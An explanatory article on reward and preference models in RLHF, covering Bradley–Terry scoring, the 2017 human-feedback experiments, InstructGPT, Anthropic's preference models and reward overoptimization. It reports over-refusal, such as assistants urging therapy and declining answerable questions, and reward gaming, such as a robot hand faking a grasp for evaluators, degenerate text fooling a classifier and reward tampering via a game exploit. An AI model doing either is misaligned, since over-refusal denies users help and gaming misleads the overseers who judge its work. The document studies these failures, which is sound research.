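# Reward models and preference models: learned scores of human preference in AI training

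## How a score is learned from human choices

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a second or two of a robot's movement, and returns a single number, which should be higher for outputs that people prefer. Developers fit the network to a record of human choices, then train the other system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has become a common step in turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

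The terms *policy* and *reward* come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For a program that plays a video game, the policy maps what is on the screen to a joystick move; for a language model, it is the probability the model gives to each possible answer to a prompt. A *reward* is a number that grades what the policy did, and training changes the policy to raise the average reward. In an Atari game, the reward is the game's score. A conversation has no built-in score, so the reward model provides one.

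### Comparisons instead of marks

A reward can be hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and a simple function often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. Even a formula that works takes effort to write. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post on the same research, reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip, and the resulting flip was less elegant than one learned from human choices.

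Researchers collect a small number of human judgments and train a network to predict the rest, because the system practices for hundreds or thousands of hours, too long for a person to grade all of it. Demonstrating the task is also difficult in some cases. Few people can show a one-legged robot how to move, for example.

Those judgments could be marks out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried marks from 1 to 10 but gave them up. Two good labelers might rank the same texts in the same order but use different parts of the scale. If most marks were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always answering 7 or 8. The marks also drifted during training, as labelers got used to the policy's changing output. Labelers who choose among answers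 don't have to decide what a 7 means, which avoids the problem of scale.

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons against learning from exact scores, using a simulated judge with access to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varies a lot, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

Comparisons are subjective and noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four texts, pairs of hired labelers made the same pick 38% of the time for positive sentiment and 46% for summaries, where chance would give 25%. The researchers, who knew the task and were trying hard, agreed only about 60% of the time. Some errors are also systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may favor a confident answer that is wrong. Collecting more labels of the same kind does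 not average out such errors.

Two older ideas are closely related to learning a score from human choices. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict its environment, and its "reward model" approximates the true reward that the environment will give. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as an ordinary regression problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the problem to Stuart Russell in 1998. Several reward functions can fit the same behavior equally well, so demonstrations alone do not determine which one the expert had in mind. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes inverse reinforcement learning as the same problem at a high level as learning from human preferences, but with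 methods so different that people usually study the two separately.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Something has to connect a choice between two answers to a score for each. Nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s for ranking players in tournaments. Give answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B). The probability that a person prefers A is then

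P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand form depends only on the difference between the scores. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the expected result of a game. A one-point difference between the scores here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the network's weights change until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

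loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and the training program averages it over all pairs. The table shows what the formula gives for a few gaps, where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of the choice people made | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

If the network scores the preferred response two points above the other, the loss is small and the weights barely change. Scoring it two points below makes the loss about seventeen times as large, and training pushes the two scores toward the right order.

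Now suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1, which gives a prediction of 88% for A. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 88%, so a score of 103 means nothing by itself. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that this leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. If people only ever compare answers to the same question, we cannot tell from their choices whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good tax calculation.

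In a language-model system, the scorer is usually a language model with its last stage replaced. In the common design Lambert describes, the network processes the prompt and the answer, and a small added layer turns its internal state at the final token (the last word-piece of the text) into one number. Developers usually train for only one pass through the comparison data, because a large network soon starts to memorize it.

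### Preferences that go in a circle

Giving each answer a single score ranks all the answers in one order. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the scores must satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so the formula must predict that A beats C. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Group preferences can form a circle even when each labeler is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Fitted to these votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although one answer in each pair wins 67% of the votes. A single person can also produce a circle by judging accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

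Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI ratings of answers on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following, and built circles by changing the criterion at each link, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and so on back to A. They made four such datasets of 216 to 363 cases each. A Bradley–Terry scorer built on a small language model predicted 50.0% to 62.9% of the preferences correctly, while their own model predicted 100% correctly on all four datasets. Their model gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one, and compares two answers by combining their lists in a way that can represent a circle.

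The result mainly confirms the algebra rather than measuring a practical loss, because the researchers deliberately included circular preferences and tested on cases from the training data, though with different pairings. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the new model beat Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points with a two-billion-parameter base model and by 1.3 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. This could mean that circular preferences are real but fairly rare in ordinary data, or that the benchmark contains few of them.

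Differences in taste among labelers cause problems even when their combined choices don't form a circle. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), no finite set of pairwise choices is enough to identify the mixture of tastes that produced it; that requires rankings of three or more answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes another problem that arises when labelers are inattentive. If a labeler skims and tends to pick the longer answer when in doubt, each choice reflects some real preference, weighted by attention, plus a habit. The paper includes a proof that for any set of scores, some pattern of habits would explain the same choices, so a larger network or more data of the same kind cannot separate preference from habit. Doing so requires outside information, such as an assumption about the habits.

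### The 2017 experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up an existing idea, learning a reward from human choices, to deep neural networks. Earlier systems had handled small problems, often with features that researchers had picked by hand. The 2017 design is still recognizable in current systems.

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy played the game or moved the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, the system cut pairs of clips from this behavior, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and showed them to a person, who could choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The third refitted the reward model, which the researchers called a reward predictor, to the comparisons gathered so far. Choices between clips of new behavior kept correcting the predictor as training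 went on.

The predictor scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those scores. Human choices between whole clips could therefore train a network to score every step the policy took. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded comparisons marked "can't tell". They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference could never exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores.

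"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used an ensemble of three predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized scores. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs people compared. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. This method was rough, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

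On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons and no access to the true reward performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with that reward. On the task with a four-legged "ant", human feedback worked better than simulated feedback based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. Results on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the method beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score because people gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, even before overtaking it. In Qbert, the method never got past the first level with human feedback; short clips of that game can be hard to judge. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, so small differences in performance mean little.

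The best-known result was a backflip, for which no built-in reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took one of the researchers less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice in the background. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that each run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage, so human judgment was no longer the overwhelming cost.

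In the same project, when the team gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless volleys. Bad judgment was not the cause, because the judge was simulated and always preferred the clip with the higher true score. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the project, explains that the policy moves into situations on which the predictor has had no feedback, the predictor overestimates the score there, and the policy then pursues the mistaken estimate. Fresh comparisons during training correct the estimate.

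In another task, a robot hand had to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Fresh comparisons would not have helped, because the score matched the human judgments and those judgments were wrong, whereas in Pong the score had drifted away from the judgments. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

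Something similar happened with text two years later, when Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels to train a policy to summarize news articles. The policy learned to copy, and 98% of its sentences came whole from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions didn't forbid it. The researchers also suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences because this was quick.

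### The objective for language models

The setting is simpler for a language model than for a robot. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives the complete answer one score. Training could simply raise the average score. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that, using an automatic sentiment classifier to score the answers, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The classifier had been trained on product reviews, and its scores for nonsensical text were worthless.

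Their remedy was to charge the policy for moving away from where it began:

objective = expected score − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here, it is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is now than it was at the start. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If the starting policy gave two answers 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If the trained policy always gives an answer that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the starting policy, the divergence is 20.7. A penalty on KL divergence therefore discourages gibberish much more than a shift among sensible answers.

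The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries, with scores scaled so that the starting policy's answers had a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, the one-in-a-billion answer would have to score about two standard deviations better to offset its penalty. They used the penalty to keep some variety in the answers, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's training data still apply, and, in the tasks where people judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

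The objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Adding 100 to every score still changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it.

The penalty limits how far a policy moves, but only the score determines the direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states formally. An earlier accident at OpenAI illustrated this. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while seeking the text that people would rate lowest. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing only fluent,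 sexually explicit text.

Some large training runs in 2025 dropped the KL penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). One used fixed rules instead of a learned score, and the team behind another argued that a policy learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. The formula remains in use, including where no human preferences are involved. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, with the same KL term subtracted.

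## How laboratories and explainers have used the terms

Christiano and colleagues called their network a "reward predictor" in 2017. By 2018, researchers at DeepMind were calling this kind of network a "reward model". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also used "reward modeling" to name a research agenda for making AI agents behave as their users intend. OpenAI kept the term "reward model" when it applied the method to language models, while Anthropic used "preference model".

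### Reward modeling as a research agenda

In the DeepMind agenda, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. This split helps developers diagnose failures such as a cleaning robot that keeps breaking vases, because they can check whether the reward model gives broken vases a high score or the policy has failed to learn what the score rewards. It also means that a person giving feedback has to judge only the outcome, while the learning algorithm works out which of the robot's many movements led to it.

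Leike and colleagues wrote that reward modeling assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a graph exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, since judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering. They argued that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

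Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. For these, the agenda proposes *recursive reward modeling*, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. Suppose developers want a system that writes fantasy novels. Having people read and grade thousands of whole novels would cost far too much, so the developers first use ordinary reward modeling to train assistants on smaller tasks that a person can judge: summarizing a plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. A person then uses the assistants' reports to grade the novels, and the developers use those grades to train the reward model for the novel-writing system. That system could then help people judge even harder tasks.

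The main objection is that mistakes may accumulate. If each generation of assistants preserved 95% of what the user cares about, and the losses compounded, only about 60% would be left after ten generations. Leike and colleagues treated this as an open question. If each stage could reduce the errors of the one before, for example with assistants trained to look for mistakes, one could argue for the whole chain as in a proof by induction. They offered no experiment showing such a reduction. The division of labor can also leave gaps. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, nothing in the reward stops the novelist from writing a senseless one. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), adds that people also need tools for looking inside both the reward model and the agent, to prevent deceptive or disastrous behavior.

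Even without recursion, a policy can exploit errors in the score. Leike and colleagues called this reward gaming, "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They distinguished it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, a flaw in the game Super Mario World lets players run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory use it to raise its own score. A more accurate reward model would help against gaming, but preventing tampering requires more secure software and hardware.

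The agenda covered the case of one agent and one user, and left open whose preferences the model should learn. OpenAI had to settle that question in practice when it hired people to compare texts.

### OpenAI's summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that summarized Reddit posts, the first in this line of OpenAI systems to beat human writers in its labelers' judgment. The earlier system tended to copy whole sentences, which hired labelers had liked and the researchers had not. To avoid this, the researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with them. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% at which the researchers agreed with one another.

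The team collected about 65,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained policies against it. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time.

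Stiennon and colleagues also examined what the reward model had learned. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when labelers' small edits improved a summary but also made it shorter. It scored those improved versions higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred them 76% of the time.

They then trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting policy. Labelers preferred the summaries produced with light optimization. With more optimization, their approval fell while the predicted approval stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The same thing happened with ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with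 a human-written one. ROUGE was a worse target, since quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, continued text and often ignored instructions. Asked for a story, it might produce more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned it into InstructGPT in three steps, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

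In the first step, labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by labelers and others submitted by OpenAI's customers.

The second step produced the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, this repetition caused the network to overfit within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together, which also meant that the network had to process each answer only once.

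The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A larger one would have needed more compute, and its training could be unstable. Since adding a constant to every score does not change the model's predictions, the team shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

In the third step, the policy answered about 31,000 more customer prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted it to raise the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty. This made the policy worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on predicting ordinary text reversed most of the decline. Raising the KL penalty did not work as well.

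Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where an answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When instructed to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, so obeying harmful instructions is consistent with what the reward model learned.

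When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers suspected that they had also caused this response by instructing labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

The demonstrations and rankings came from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI and chose with a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. The researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers whose prompts were used also shaped the data. Many of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that this group was the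 right source of preferences.

The 85% figure comes from much the same group, so it may not reflect other people's preferences. A second set of labelers, who had produced no training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers in it. These results suggest that the reward model had not just memorized individual tastes. But the new labelers came from the same vendors, so the tests are weak evidence about the preferences of people in other countries or lines of work.

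OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its paid service for developers, and called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. OpenAI said the InstructGPT training procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of GPT-3's original training.

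OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the reward model, the company randomly picked messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. It repeated the process several times.

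In the announcement, OpenAI also traced some of the chatbot's faults to this training. It said ChatGPT was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly because of overoptimization. The summarization work had already found a bias toward length. On false answers, OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to draw on, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

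### Anthropic's preference models

An early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used the term "preference model" for a scorer trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss that OpenAI used. The paper compared preference models with models trained simply to imitate the better text in each pair. Preference models were much better at telling good from bad on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization. On these tasks, imitation has to either use only the very best examples, which are few, or copy mediocre ones. The two methods did about equally well on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests.

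Good human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues looked for free ones on the internet. They added a stage called *preference model pretraining* between a language model's ordinary training and its training on human comparisons. The data came from three sources:

- **Stack Exchange**, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave 5.8 million pairs of answers. Each answer's grade was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it. An accepted answer with 15 upvotes therefore got a 5, and an unaccepted one with 3 upvotes got a 2.
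- **Reddit** gave 1.1 million pairs of comments, in which the comment with more upvotes counted as better.
- **Wikipedia** gave 1.4 million pairs from edits that undid suspected vandalism. The repaired passage counted as better than the vandalized one.

This stage helped most when human comparisons were scarce. With 500 pairs for the final task, it clearly improved the accuracy of models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. The gains carried over to tasks very different from Stack Exchange, such as judging summaries or simple ethical questions.

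The researchers got better results when they attached the label "good" or "bad" to each text and trained the model to score the correct label above the wrong one than when they taught the ranking directly. On average this raised later accuracy by 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. They thought this was because a model that has learned Reddit's ranking has to unlearn it when the new task ranks things differently, while a looser sense of good and bad transfers more easily. Training on the preference loss alone often did worse than skipping the stage. The stage helped only when the model also kept learning to predict the better text word by word. The researchers guessed that without this, the model relied on trivial clues such as length.

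Anthropic then used such models to train an assistant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which Anthropic treated as the worse reply in training. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because the two goals can conflict. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the most helpful reply is also the most harmful. A large model trained on both kinds of data learned to handle both.

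Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to balance in the assistant. Some early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how they had collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores near the top for harmlessness. The data also contained few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests, because workers kept steering the conversation toward the worse reply. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

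Anthropic's preference models could also score fluent but inaccurate replies too highly. In one test, the company's researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The preference models strongly favored the wrong explanation. This may be partly because their training data contained only text from AI models, not people.

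A preference model is in substance the same thing as a reward model. Bai and colleagues used the preference model's score directly as the reward, and they described OpenAI's InstructGPT scorers as preference models too. Askell and colleagues wrote of preference models that are "re-purposed as reward models". "Preference model" describes what the network learns to predict, and "reward model" describes what its score is for. The laboratories did build their scorers differently. Anthropic's, for instance, went up to 52 billion parameters and had the extra pretraining, but either laboratory could have made these choices under either name. Anthropic still used "preference model" at the end of 2022 in *Constitutional AI*, which introduced a method of replacing some human judgments with an AI model's.

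### Explainers and teachers

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, brought the DeepMind term to a wider audience in a 2019 video titled *Training AI Without Writing A Reward Function, with Reward Modelling*. The method still uses a reward function, but a neural network learns it from examples, so nobody has to write it by hand.

In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted on a blog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward in RLHF "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans", as opposed to the real objective of solving problems correctly. Karpathy added that training cannot run for long because the model soon learns to game the reward model. The summarization experiments support this warning. In InstructGPT's results, however, the answers that labelers liked better also contained about half as many invented facts on tasks tied to a given text, so the apparent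 and actual quality of answers can improve together for a while.

Karpathy also asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Tests can now supply much of the reward for the code, but they help little with the joke, for which a learned score of human preference remains one of the few options.

Knox (2023), in the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, used "preference model" in a second sense, for the rule by which a person with a hidden reward function is assumed to choose between two options. The Bradley–Terry formula is a preference model in this sense, and the reward model is what researchers recover by assuming that people follow it. Anthropic used the phrase for the trained network itself. If the assumed rule is wrong, the network can fit the recorded choices and still produce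 scores that don't reflect what people want.

*Lecture 8* on Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, warns against treating rewards and preferences as the same thing. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it correctly predicts people's choices, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model will work well for training a policy. A reward model that is right about 95% of ordinary pairs can still give very high scores to a few strange answers, and training a policy to raise its score pushes the policy toward those answers.

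## Overoptimization: when a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimization means continuing to raise a policy's reward-model score after its answers have stopped improving and started getting worse. Researchers call the learned score the *proxy reward* and the standard it is meant to approximate the *gold reward*. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

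### Why selection also picks errors

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*: draw n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The top scorer among a hundred answers is probably a good answer, but it probably also has an error in its favor, since both raise the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve:

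expected gain in quality = gain in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, on average. If the error variance is three times the quality variance, the answer is half a point better. The gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so random error of this kind cannot explain a decline in quality.

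Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them, but their scores keep rising.

### Measuring the decline

Tracking this effect with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer that this model scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and recorded the proxy and gold-standard scores throughout.

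They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that improvement. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward on the best-of-n curve is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at d = 4 and returns to zero at d = 5, where the answers are no better than before optimization.

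The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so in this example the gold reward peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt and would fall back to zero at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much farther from its start, but it also needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't mean equal optimization under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike.

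The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up when tested on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models resisted overoptimization better. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α could be held constant across sizes. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller policies.

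Because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, the experiment cannot show what happens when labelers misjudge an answer, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 design and may have had some errors in common, which would hide part of the decline. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues thought such manipulation might break the pattern in future systems. OpenAI had seen the same rise and fall with human labelers in its 2020 summarization work, so the pattern is not an artifact of the synthetic setup.

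### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let K be the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The achievable gain then grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

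The argument treats optimization as picking the best of many random answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others, so on average no method can beat the best of those 2M. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because a policy with budget K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

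When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula also suggests that having ten times as many comparisons justifies letting the policy move only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, barely more than the 99.0% for a plain logarithm but well above the 80.3% for a square root of M. The new formula's advantage was clearer with larger proxies. The experiment supports the claim that returns on data diminish very quickly, at least when a model does the labeling and the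 developer picks the best of many existing answers. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or policy training, and their theory assumes that all the pairs are chosen in advance.

### KL penalties and ensembles

Most developers' first defense is the KL penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence its gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

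Another defense is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds. Suppose four of them give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 11. The average is 3, so the mistake still raises the answer's score. To be more cautious, Coste and colleagues tried using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

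To imitate careless labelers, they also flipped 25% of the synthetic labels. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented any decline, while the plain average did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced the decline, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and the resulting policy was significantly worse.

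*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results from human preference data. It also used ensembles of five reward models, and found that they worked better when each member came from a separately pretrained language model. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored such an ensemble's choices above the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

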